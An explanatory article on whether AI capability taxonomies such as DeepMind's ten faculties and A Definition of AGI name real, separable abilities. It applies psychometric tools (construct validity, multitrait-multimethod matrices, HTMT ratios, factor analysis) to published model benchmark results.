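# Testing whether AI capability categories are real and separable

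## What does it mean for an AI capability to be real and separable?

A capability taxonomy is a list of named abilities, or faculties, meant to cover what an AI system can do. Researchers usually borrow the names from the study of human cognition (attention, memory, reasoning) and group tests under each one, so that a system receives a profile of scores instead of a single total. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists ten faculties. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also divides intelligence into ten domains, and describes the models of its time as "jagged" because they were proficient at tasks that need knowledge but badly deficient in storing long-term memories. Such profiles are informative only if models have the named abilities and those abilities differ from one another. Psychologists faced the same problem with human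 tests, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it dates from the 1950s.

Two published scores illustrate the difficulty. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 language models on six tasks, each assigned to a cognitive domain. In a typical item of the 90-item metacognition task, the model judges whether a claim is true and rates its confidence. The score depends on how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The executive-function task has 88 questions about magnitudes, such as whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger, and is scored on accuracy alone. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored .489 on metacognition and 1.00 on executive function. A reader would naturally conclude that R1 is weak at metacognition and strong at executive function.

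That conclusion depends on two claims. First, the tests labeled "metacognition" must measure something in common, and so must the tests of executive function. Second, what the metacognition tests measure in common must differ from what the executive function tests do. If the tests under a label have nothing in common, the score of .489 describes only performance on 90 items. If the two labels cover the same ability, the gap between the scores reflects the difficulty and scoring of the tasks.

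Cacioli attributes R1's low metacognition score to blanket caution rather than a missing ability, based on how often R1 withdrew its answers. After each answer on the first five tasks, a prompt let the model keep or withdraw it. R1 withdrew 91 to 99 percent of its answers, and on four of the five tasks nearly all the withdrawn answers were correct. This explanation is plausible but still an inference, because the metacognition score comes from the confidence ratings and the paper analyses the withdrawals separately.

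### The terms

A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from test scores. For example, an evaluator infers a model's reasoning ability from its answers to reasoning problems. The problems come from a benchmark, which is a set of test items and a rule for scoring them, such as Cacioli's 88 magnitude items marked right or wrong. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers often report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, while users want to know whether a system can do mathematics and have little interest in its score on any one mathematics test.

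Construct validity is the degree to which a test's scores reflect what people take them to measure. BBQ, a set of questions built to detect social bias, may have low construct validity when scored by accuracy. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings by BBQ accuracy resemble those on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. A good BBQ accuracy score may therefore be evidence of good reasoning and give a buyer little information about bias.

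Reliability is the share of score variation that repeats when the measurement is repeated. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 models text versions of 13 psychology tasks and estimated reliability by comparing halves or alternative forms of each test. Twelve tasks had reliabilities between .869 and .999. The thirteenth, in which a model bets on its own answers, had a reliability of only .515, so about half of the variation in scores between models on that task is noise. Under the usual model of measurement error, a score that noisy cannot correlate above roughly .72 (the square root of .515) with anything, including a perfect measure of the same construct.

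In AI, "reliable" can also describe a model that answers consistently. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts, measures whether a model answers simple questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A model can fail at random on individual prompts while its average score over several hundred barely changes between runs. Psychologists would call that score reliable, even though the model is inconsistent.

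Reliable scores may still measure the wrong thing, so the psychology blog Replication Index (2019) calls reliability necessary but insufficient for construct validity. If a reasoning benchmark's items leaked into training data, the scores might consistently rank models by how much each had memorised.

The two claims behind the reading of R1's scores are called convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that tests of the same construct correlate with one another, so models that do well on one working-memory test should do well on another. Hou and colleagues found that two working-memory tests, digit span (repeating a string of digits) and n-back (reporting whether a letter matches the one two or three places earlier), correlate at .317 in people but only .076 across models. Noise cannot explain the drop, since the model scores in that comparison had a reliability of at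 least .972. Discriminant validity means that tests of different constructs correlate less than tests of the same construct do. A new metacognition test should correlate more with other metacognition tests than with tests of executive function. Some correlation between the two groups is still acceptable, and Burnell and colleagues expect their faculties to overlap and build on one another.

### Cronbach and Meehl's network

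An employer can check an aptitude test against later job performance, but there is no comparable standard for testing anxiety, or metacognition in a language model. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed this problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They proposed that a construct takes its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. These laws may connect constructs with each other, constructs with observations, or observations with other observations. They called the system of laws a nomological network, and accepted a construct as scientific only if some of its laws involved observable things.

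Their worked example is an imaginary test X, which correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If X is used only to predict sweating, this correlation needs no interpretation. But if someone proposes that X measures proneness to anxiety, others could propose that it measures academic ambition instead. Further findings help decide between the two. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under painful shocks, and .68 with an established anxiety scale. If X measured ambition, it should correlate with social class, vocational aims and value orientation, but those correlations are almost zero. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they eliminate the competing explanation.

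A network for metacognition in models would contain similar predictions. A model that is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones should also withdraw wrong answers more often than right ones, and should ask for a hint on questions it would otherwise miss. These measures should correlate with one another, but only weakly with a general readiness to decline questions. The weak correlation matters because a model that withdraws nearly every answer, as R1 does, also withdraws its wrong ones.

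Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, works the idea through for reasoning. He starts from a standard theory of human abilities, in which reasoning should go with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence, and he wants benchmark builders to write down such expectations before they write any items. Adding up the scores of several reasoning tasks is not enough for him, since a sum can be computed for any collection of tasks. He concedes that a theory of human cognition may not transfer to models. He would start there anyway, because people who hear that a model "reasons" will interpret the word as they do for humans. (Other philosophers set a higher bar and require that the construct exist and cause the scores.)

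When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the network or the design of the study. Desai and colleagues face this ambiguity when two reasoning benchmarks correlate weakly. One benchmark may be invalid, or the builders may have meant different things by "reasoning". Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is a young craft. Cronbach and Meehl also allow investigators to revise the network, provided they test the revision on new data. Without that condition, defenders of a taxonomy could protect it from any bad result by redefining a capability.

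Validity in this account comes in degrees. Suppose creativity is defined to exclude knowledge, and a test of creativity correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 percent (.40 squared) of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that draws on creativity, about 36 percent is relevant, so the true share of relevant variance is between 36 and 84 percent. Validity also belongs to interpretations of a test, since, as Cronbach and Meehl write, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

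Psychology has not met this standard. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* argues that few researchers follow the 1955 recommendations, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. A benchmark builder who adapts a famous human task therefore cannot assume that someone has already validated it.

### Evidence that falls short

A high score doesn't show that a capability is real or separable. A model may do well because it has the ability in question, because it is good at most things, or because the answers were in its training data. Very high scores can even make both claims harder to test. Five of the eleven models in Cacioli's published table score .989 or 1.00 on executive function. On 88 items, those scores differ by one answer, so there is almost no variation among these five models to correlate with other scores.

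Agreement among experts on a definition is more useful, since people who mean different things by a word cannot accept the same evidence about it. But agreement settles only what the word means. Burnell and colleagues define metacognition as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. They define executive functions as abilities that support goal-directed behaviour, including planning, inhibition and cognitive flexibility. Both definitions are sensible, but a model that holds back a doubtful answer is both controlling its own processing and inhibiting a response, so we cannot tell from the definitions alone which score the behaviour should raise.

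Items that appear to measure the right ability can also mislead. Cronbach and Meehl cite a test of reasoning about data in which scores depended heavily on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item was about. The betting task in CogBattery, which appears to test self-knowledge directly by having test-takers bet on their own answers, has a similar flaw when language models take it. Of the 54 models tested, 37 always placed the same bet, including one that answered 86.7 percent of the underlying questions correctly and always bet low. Hou and colleagues then reran 51 of the models with the bets labelled A and B, and swapped the labels. Thirty models picked the same letter at least 90 percent of the time, whichever amount it stood for, so their bets mostly reflect a preference for a letter.

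### Three ways to justify a category

Some disputes about taxonomies arise because people defend a category in one sense and use it in another. The most modest defence is that a category helps to organise tests. Burnell and colleagues describe their taxonomy as "a practical framework for evaluation" and a starting point, and they list construct validity among the sources of uncertainty in any score. A category of this kind is useful if it helps evaluators notice what they have left out. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, which announced a competition for new benchmarks, used the taxonomy's faculties this way when it gave metacognition and executive functions separate tracks because both had too few good tests. Correlations between scores have little bearing on whether those separate tracks were sensible.

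A category may also predict performance on new tasks. Burnell and colleagues come close to claiming this when they suggest that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. Evidence for the claim must show that adding the category's scores to an overall average improves predictions of performance on tasks outside the category.

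The strongest claim is that a category names a distinct ability. Cronbach and Meehl say investigators may use the dimensions that statistics extract from test scores as a "working reference frame" to organise results, or may call them "real dimensions" and accept a much heavier burden of proof. Hou and colleagues do not make this claim about their own groups of tasks, whose labels, they write, "describe paradigm origins, not established model abilities." Someone who calls R1 weak in metacognition and strong in executive function is making the stronger claim and has to meet the heavier burden of proof.

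Measuring several dimensions can improve predictions of a category's scores even when that category is not a separate dimension. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, on twelve benchmarks. Four of these were economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or work with software tools. Under a rule fixed before the analysis, these four did not form a dimension of their own. Yet a summary of the other benchmarks along several dimensions predicted a held-out economic score better than their plain average did. The gain was small, from 77 to 81 percent of the variation explained, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. The several-dimension summary also improved forecasts for the eight other benchmarks, so the result shows that a single average omits useful information but gives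 no special support to the label "economic".

### Why separability needs many models

A gap between one model's scores on two tests cannot show that the tests measure different things. Suppose that four models score .90, .80, .70 and .60 on test A, and .50, .40, .30 and .20 on test B. Every model scores 40 points lower on B, but the models rank the same on both tests and the scores correlate perfectly, so the gap reflects only B's greater difficulty. If the same models instead scored .30, .50, .20 and .40 on B, the average gap would still be 40 points, but the correlation would be zero. Calculating a correlation subtracts each test's average, which removes the difference in difficulty. The correlation then measures whether models that score above average on one test also do so on the other, which requires scores from more than one model.

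Burnell and colleagues propose to place each system within the distribution of human scores, which would put a low percentile in metacognition and a high one in executive function on a common scale. But a common scale does not show that the two faculties are separate in models. Digit span and n-back scores are correlated in people but almost uncorrelated in models, which is a reason not to assume that human groupings carry over.

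The results also depend on how many models are tested and which ones. Cacioli reports a correlation of .17 between two aspects of metacognition, judging an answer after giving it and deciding beforehand whether to ask for help. With 20 models, the 95 percent interval runs from −.29 to .57, which Cacioli acknowledges is compatible with either no relation or a fairly strong one. Models from one developer share data and methods, so an added model is not always a new case. The 54 models in CogBattery come from 23 families, and Hou and colleagues therefore resample whole families when they estimate uncertainty. If a sample runs from very small models to very large ones, size raises scores on most tests together, and Kearns warns that an apparent ability may then reflect little more than size.

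Even a large and varied sample of models shows only how models differ from one another. Two mechanisms could be separate inside every model and still improve together as developers train better systems, so they would look like one ability in a comparison across models.

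## Which capabilities do the taxonomies name, and how have they been checked?

In Google DeepMind's taxonomy of March 2026, Burnell and colleagues classify what a system can accomplish, regardless of its architecture or internal mechanisms, so that one list can cover both people and very different machines. They took the list from research on human cognition and offer it as a hypothesis about what a system needs to be both highly capable and highly general. They think it likely that some human abilities will prove irrelevant to machines and that machines will have abilities people lack.

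### DeepMind's ten faculties

Eight of the faculties are meant as building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of these.

In an appendix, Burnell and colleagues divide each faculty into narrower abilities. Metacognition has three parts:

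- Metacognitive knowledge is what a system knows about its own limitations, its ways of learning, the contents of its memory and its habits of behaviour.
- Metacognitive monitoring includes estimating whether an answer is right, judging how well learning is going, noticing errors and telling where a piece of information came from.
- Metacognitive control means acting on that knowledge and monitoring, for instance by correcting an error or changing a learning strategy.

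Executive functions cover six abilities: setting goals and keeping to them, planning a sequence of actions, suppressing a habitual response when the goal requires a different one (inhibitory control), switching between tasks or ways of thinking (cognitive flexibility), choosing between competing responses (conflict resolution), and manipulating information held in memory, as in mental arithmetic (working memory).

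The evaluation protocol has three stages. First, evaluators give the system a broad suite of tasks for each faculty, using private test items, several formats and an outside audit. Next, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, evaluators combine the results for each faculty into one score and calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. A system that falls below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness. One at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

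Combining the tasks makes sense only if they measure something in common. Suppose a system outperforms 90 percent of people at estimating its own confidence but only 10 percent at correcting its errors. Its metacognition score would fall near the middle of the human range, which describes neither ability. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that a score may mislead if the tasks fail to isolate the intended faculty or if the answers have leaked into training data. They ask evaluators to quantify the uncertainty, but no stage of the protocol tests whether the ten faculties are distinct.

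The paper's evidence for the distinctions comes from people. For example, it notes that learning a skill can be separable from learning facts, and cites a study of people with amnesia who could still acquire a new skill. It also cites evidence that the brain's handling of edges and colours can be separable from its recognition of objects. Such findings are good evidence about human minds, but both examples concern abilities within a single faculty (learning in the first, perception in the second), so they don't show whether the faculties are separable from each other. The paper reports no scores from actual models, and its three example profiles describe hypothetical systems.

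The contest that Burnell and colleagues announced alongside the taxonomy ran on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. It had five tracks (learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition), and entrants had a month to compete for $200,000 in prizes. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes entering one benchmark for metacognition and winning the executive functions track with another.

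### Where the definitions overlap

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that several abilities could fit under more than one faculty. The taxonomy places selective attention, the ability to focus on what matters and ignore the rest, under attention, but it is "often considered an executive function". Metacognitive control is "sometimes considered an executive function" too. Working memory is listed under executive functions, although it requires memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. Metacognitive knowledge could be a special case of world knowledge, which the taxonomy places under memory. A psychologist who moved metacognitive control to executive functions and metacognitive knowledge to memory would leave only monitoring under metacognition.

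The definitions create other overlaps that the appendix does not point out. In the Stroop task, a psychology test, a person sees the word "red" printed in blue and must name the colour of the ink. The person has to ignore the word, which the taxonomy calls perceptual inhibition and puts under attention. They also have to suppress the habit of reading, which counts as inhibitory control, an executive function. An evaluator could reasonably record a Stroop score under either attention or executive functions.

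Abilities can be separate even if their definitions overlap, but the overlap makes their scores harder to interpret. If an evaluator counts the same selective-attention task toward both attention and executive functions, the two scores will tend to correlate because both include that task. Moving the working-memory tasks from executive functions to memory would change a model's score on both faculties even though the model had not changed. Anyone who reports a correlation between two faculties therefore has to state which tasks counted toward each, and preferably fix the assignment before seeing the scores.

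The border between learning and memory is better defined. Burnell and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate, but they describe two failures that would tell them apart, and an experimenter could look for both. A system that recalls what it already knew but cannot take in a correction has a learning failure, while one that takes in the correction and later loses it has a memory failure. The appendix offers no comparable test for telling metacognitive control from executive control.

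Tools make the definitions even less clear. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating whole systems, including any built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work and people will use the complete product. But they point out that a system that looks up historical events online during a memory test demonstrates its ability to search rather than its memory.

### The human model behind *A Definition of AGI*

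*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, which psychologists built from correlations between test scores. Kyllonen traces the model to Charles Spearman in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, a chapter in an older volume from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In 1904 Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, a single unobserved variable that influences performance on nearly every test.

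In 1938 Louis Thurstone gave a wider range of tests to a larger group of college students and found evidence of narrower abilities, including verbal comprehension, spatial visualisation and perceptual speed. Such findings come from factor analysis, which looks for a small number of unobserved variables (latent factors) that would explain why some tests correlate more strongly with each other than with the rest. Later researchers showed that Spearman and Thurstone could both be right. A vocabulary test score, for instance, can depend on a general factor, a broad verbal ability and something specific to vocabulary.

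In 1993 John Carroll supported this picture with a reanalysis of 460 datasets from almost a century of research. He arranged the results in three levels, with the general factor at the top, eight broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which reflects what they have learned. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model merges Carroll's scheme with an earlier one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn.

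The model has far more data behind its categories than any AI taxonomy, yet psychologists still dispute it. Kyllonen reports that the general factor accounts for 30 to 70 percent of the variation between people on any one test. Because the broad abilities overlap so heavily, critics argue that the model contains too many abilities and that profiles of several scores are often unjustified. Carroll also relied partly on his own judgement to decide which factors from different datasets were the same. A rival model, with verbal, perceptual and image-rotation abilities under the general factor, fits some datasets better, but one of its developers concedes that it cannot settle the dispute, because no task measures exactly one ability.

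Evidence from people also raises doubts about the boundaries between DeepMind's categories. According to Kyllonen, executive function, working memory, attention and fluid intelligence overlap strongly in people. Psychologists usually measure fluid intelligence with reasoning tests, so three of DeepMind's building blocks (attention, reasoning and executive functions) may be hard to tell apart even in humans, whose cognition inspired them.

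*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI* with a version of the human model that has 16 broad abilities. By its account, Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted the human model to machines by dropping six physical or sensory abilities and forming the domains from the rest. Three of the domains cover memory (working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval) and two cover the senses (vision and hearing). The others are general knowledge, mathematics, literacy, speed and on-the-spot reasoning. The domains don't all match the remaining abilities one to one, because *A Definition of AGI* splits the single ability for long-term storage and retrieval into two domains and combines the separate abilities for processing speed and reaction time into one.

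*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) sensibly points out that the human theory limits anyone who proposes a definition of AGI, because they cannot rewrite it to suit a favoured system, but that they still choose how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and combine the scores. The machine version therefore does not inherit all the stability of the human one. The retrieval domain, for example, combines fluency in producing ideas with avoiding hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes present as fact. Critics of the human model already object to grouping idea production with knowledge retrieval. In a language model, fluency and avoiding hallucinations might even conflict, since a system that produces ideas freely may also invent facts.

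*A Definition of AGI* scores only two models, so its model scores offer almost no evidence that could settle such doubts. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 scored higher in seven domains and the same in three. With only two models, any two domains where the scores differ correlate perfectly, positively or negatively, so these figures cannot show which domains belong together.

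*A Definition of AGI* describes its domains as deeply interdependent. Advanced mathematics problems need both mathematical ability and on-the-spot reasoning, and questions about other people's beliefs need reasoning and general knowledge. A system can also use one ability to cover for another. For instance, developers put entire codebases into a model's prompt so that it can work with information it cannot store permanently. A model allowed this workaround in a test will appear to have long-term memory. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore favour tests of narrow abilities over general tasks that a system might solve by substituting one ability for another.

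In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the single AGI score and calls the framework a flat checklist. Each domain counts for 10 percent, so a system that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on memory storage gets nine points from the two, even though it may be unable to retain anything between sessions. *A Definition of AGI* anticipates this problem and recommends publishing all ten domain scores alongside the total, which helps only if the domains are distinct.

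### Taxonomies designed with machines in mind

Another chapter in the OECD volume, Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, already warned of the danger of borrowing human categories. Two different abilities may look like one in human data because they correlate in people, and similar abilities may look separate because different genes or brain systems support them. The two working-memory tests in CogBattery fit his warning, since they correlate in people but hardly at all across models.

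He and Karina Vold had proposed an alternative in 2019. They merged lists from human psychology, animal cognition and AI research into 14 abilities, including navigation, planning, and metacognition and confidence assessment. Their main rule was to keep two abilities separate if any system could conceivably master one while failing at the other, so the rule does not depend on how abilities vary among people.

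However, the rule allows separations that few people would accept. For example, one can conceive of a system that adds three-digit numbers but fails at four-digit ones, yet few would call these separate abilities. Hernández-Orallo and Vold also had to use judgement to keep the list to a manageable length. They supported their separations with argument and existing research instead of scores from a sample of AI systems. Hernández-Orallo also doubted that anyone could build a test that measures a single ability in every kind of system, and preferred to link each test to several abilities.

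*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, July 2026) gives the most detailed of these lists, with 14 domains and 91 subskills in three layers. The "primitive" layer contains perception, attention and memory. The "constructed" layer contains reasoning, emotion, theory of mind (inferring what others believe and want) and two kinds of language competence. The "integrative" layer contains metacognition, planning, social reasoning, creativity, cultural competence and moral reasoning. Fang and colleagues placed each domain by asking how early it develops in people and which other abilities it builds on. They write that the domains are not meant as a "mutually exclusive partition of cognition", and that their procedure does not validate the proposed dependencies.

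The taxonomy was tried out on research papers instead of models' test scores. Three language models labelled the capabilities studied in 15,934 papers, and a fourth resolved many of the disagreements. Two cognitive scientists independently labelled a sample of 50 papers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was .70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so trained readers can apply the categories fairly consistently.

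Some domains often appear in the same papers. In the collection, 114 papers directly studied theory of mind and 281 directly studied social reasoning. If the two topics were unrelated, about two papers would cover both, but 62 did. This shows that researchers regard the topics as connected. It doesn't show whether models that do well on one also do well on the other, and Fang and colleagues treat the pattern as a description of research activity.

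Of the 482 papers that directly studied metacognition, 98.3 percent dealt with monitoring and only 17.0 percent with metacognitive knowledge. A result labeled "metacognition" is therefore probably a measure of monitoring, and may not reflect the other parts of metacognition.

The taxonomies also disagree about where familiar abilities belong:

| Ability | Burnell and colleagues | *A Definition of AGI* | Hernández-Orallo | Fang and colleagues |
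|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Executive functions | On-the-spot reasoning | Own category | Own category, with decision-making |
| Working memory | Executive functions | Own category | Not listed separately | Memory |
| Theory of mind | Social cognition | On-the-spot reasoning | Mind modelling and social interaction | Own category |
| Judging one's own confidence | Metacognition | Not listed separately | Metacognition | Metacognition |

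Only DeepMind's taxonomy has a faculty called executive functions, though the website for *A Definition of AGI* uses "Central Executive" as one of four headings for its domains. Fang and colleagues put cognitive flexibility under creativity, and Hernández-Orallo groups self-control with emotion. A model that improved at planning would appear to have better executive functions in one report and better reasoning in another. By contrast, the three taxonomies that list confidence judgements all place them under metacognition.

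### How often benchmark builders check validity

The taxonomies would need less evidence of their own if they could rely on benchmarks that other researchers had validated. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) investigated how common such validation is. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, for new language model benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed the 445 papers that qualified.

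About half of the papers (53.4 percent) presented some evidence of construct validity. This standard was generous, since it counted even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Only 35.2 percent compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, which is the natural first step toward showing convergent validity. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most papers cannot tell which differences between models might be noise.

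Many benchmarks also had an unclear target. Most papers (78.2 percent) defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were of concepts whose meaning is disputed. In 61.2 percent of cases the target was a composite, such as "agentic capabilities", which combines recognising a user's intent with producing correctly structured output. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such components separately.

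These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement was moderate (.524). The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper and anything published since 2024. Even so, the shortfall is too large for coding errors to explain. A taxonomy that groups existing benchmarks under its headings will include many that nobody has compared with anything else.

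GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, tests several capabilities at once. Its creators present it as a probe of informal reasoning and attribute its difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic. In DeepMind's taxonomy, understanding the text belongs to perception, calculation to reasoning, and keeping track of intermediate results to executive functions. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics but are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. They suggest rating how much of each skill every problem requires, which would help evaluators work out why a model fails.

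## How do the classical tests of separability work on AI models?

A GSM8K score depends on reading as well as arithmetic, and on how the evaluator asks the questions and marks the answers. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) made the same point about psychological tests, describing each one as a "trait-method unit". The trait is what the test should measure, such as a faculty. The method is everything about the procedure that a test of something else could share, such as a multiple-choice format. Two tests may therefore correlate because they share a trait or a method, and a single correlation cannot show which.

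These method effects can be strong. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty. The two ratings correlated .74, but the courtesy ratings correlated only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children were probably reporting a general opinion of each classmate more than either trait. To address this, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring each of at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

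### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator gives 50 models tests of two faculties, A and B. Each faculty has a multiple-choice test and a free-response test that another language model grades. The correlations in this table are invented:

| | A, multiple choice | B, multiple choice | A, free response |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, multiple choice | .60 | | |
| A, free response | .55 | .45 | |
| B, free response | .45 | .50 | .60 |

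Campbell and Fiske set four conditions:

1. Tests of the same faculty in different formats should correlate well above zero. Here they correlate .55 for A and .50 for B, so the condition holds.
2. Those correlations should exceed the ones between tests that share neither faculty nor format. Both exceed .45, though not by much.
3. They should also exceed the correlations between tests of different faculties in the same format. Those are .60, so A and B both fail.
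4. The faculties should show the same pattern of correlations whatever the format. Two faculties have only one correlation between them, so checking for a pattern takes at least three.

In this example, tests that share neither a faculty nor a format correlate at .45. Sharing a faculty raises the correlation by about .08 on average, and sharing a format raises it by .15. An evaluator who used only multiple-choice tests would see a correlation of .60 and could not tell how much of it came from the format.

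Measures often fail the third condition, which Campbell and Fiske thought typical of research on differences between people. Failing the second is more serious. In a 1936 study of social intelligence, three tests (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states) correlated between .23 and .31 with each other. They correlated more strongly, at .33 on average, with tests of general mental alertness that used a different kind of task. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data did not support social intelligence as a separate dimension.

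They then rearranged the same numbers, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social or abstract content as the methods. Comprehension and vocabulary now showed some validity, but memory did not. Whether something counts as a trait or a method therefore depends on the investigator's purpose. AI taxonomies have the same ambiguity. Someone testing reasoning would treat free response as a format, but it also draws on generation, which is one of DeepMind's ten faculties.

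Existing benchmarks rarely fill such a table, because nobody designed them to measure every concept in every format. Desai and colleagues therefore compare the average correlation between benchmarks with the same label to the average correlation between benchmarks with different labels. This is practical, but it allows format and label to overlap. If most refusal benchmarks use a language model as grader and most knowledge benchmarks use multiple choice, a low correlation between the two groups could come from the difference in label or the difference in format. Desai and colleagues examine format separately and find that it matters a good deal.

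### One ratio for the whole table

Ten faculties in three formats would produce 435 correlations, too many to compare by eye. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio condenses the comparison for each pair of faculties. It divides the average correlation between tests of different faculties by the typical correlation between tests of the same faculty. In the example, the four different-faculty correlations (.60, .60, .45 and .45) average .525. The typical same-faculty correlation is the geometric mean of .55 and .50:

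HTMT = .525 / √(.55 × .50) = .525 / .524 ≈ 1.00

The ratio estimates how strongly the faculties themselves would correlate if the tests contained no noise. Researchers usually want it below .85, though some accept .90. A ratio of 1.00 means the tests provide no evidence that the two faculties are separate.

However, two of the four correlations in the numerator come from tests that share a format. Using only the pairs that differ in format gives .45 / .524, or .86, which is just above the stricter ceiling and below the looser one. Shared formats therefore explain much of why A and B look identical. Anyone who reports the ratio should say which correlations it includes.

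The ratio also assumes that every test reflects its construct equally strongly. Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler consider this unlikely in *HTMT2*. Unusually consistent answers can make the result look better than it should. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) warn of this in *Plausible but Not Valid* for language models that fill in questionnaires in place of people.

### The correction for unreliability

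Noise lowers correlations, so two poor tests of the same ability can look like good tests of different abilities. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two tests correlate .60 and have reliabilities of .80 and .75, the estimate for noise-free tests is:

.60 / √(.80 × .75) = .60 / .775 ≈ .77

The same formula gives a ceiling of .72 for correlations with CogBattery's betting task. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio already makes a similar adjustment, so evaluators should not apply both.

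The correction handles only random error. A grader biased toward long answers makes the same mistake on every test it grades, which raises the correlations between those tests. Corrected values can also exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. With reliabilities of .50 and .60, for instance, an observed correlation of .60 becomes 1.10. Such a result suggests that the reliability estimates are too low, that the tests share errors, or that the sample is too small.

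Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, list two weaknesses of Campbell and Fiske's 1959 procedure: its raw correlations include measurement error, and it has no formal significance tests. They propose measuring each combination of trait and method with several indicators, estimating the correlations between the underlying variables, and testing Campbell and Fiske's conditions on those correlations. They demonstrate this with data on 18,047 students, covering five constructs, such as interest and achievement, in each of five school subjects. No study of AI models has close to that many test-takers.

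### Factor analysis

Factor analysis, the method behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, has this basic equation:

x = Lf + e

Here x is one model's list of test scores, and f is its levels on the latent factors. L is a table of loadings, which are how strongly each factor affects each test. The remainder, e, contains noise and anything specific to a single test.

Loadings predict the correlations between tests. If two tests load .80 and .70 on the same factor and have nothing else in common, their correlation should be .80 × .70 = .56. If they load on two different factors that correlate .50, the predicted correlation is .80 × .50 × .70 = .28. An analyst looks for loadings that reproduce the whole table of correlations.

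In exploratory factor analysis, every test may load on every factor, and the analyst has to decide how many factors to keep. Parallel analysis is a common way to choose. The analyst calculates the table's eigenvalues, which show how much of the total variation each successive dimension captures, and does the same for many random datasets with the same number of models and tests. The analyst then keeps only the dimensions that capture more variation than their counterparts in the random data.

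The invented table has eigenvalues of 2.58, .63, .47 and .32. Random data for 50 models on four unrelated tests typically produce first and second eigenvalues of about 1.3 and 1.1, so parallel analysis would keep only one factor. Of the discarded dimensions, the second mainly separates the two formats and the third mainly the two faculties. Four tests are too few for a firm conclusion, but nothing here supports splitting A from B.

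When an analyst keeps two or more factors, many different sets of loadings fit the data equally well. The analyst picks one, usually the easiest to interpret, and names the factors. A factor called "reasoning" therefore reflects the analyst's judgement as well as the data.

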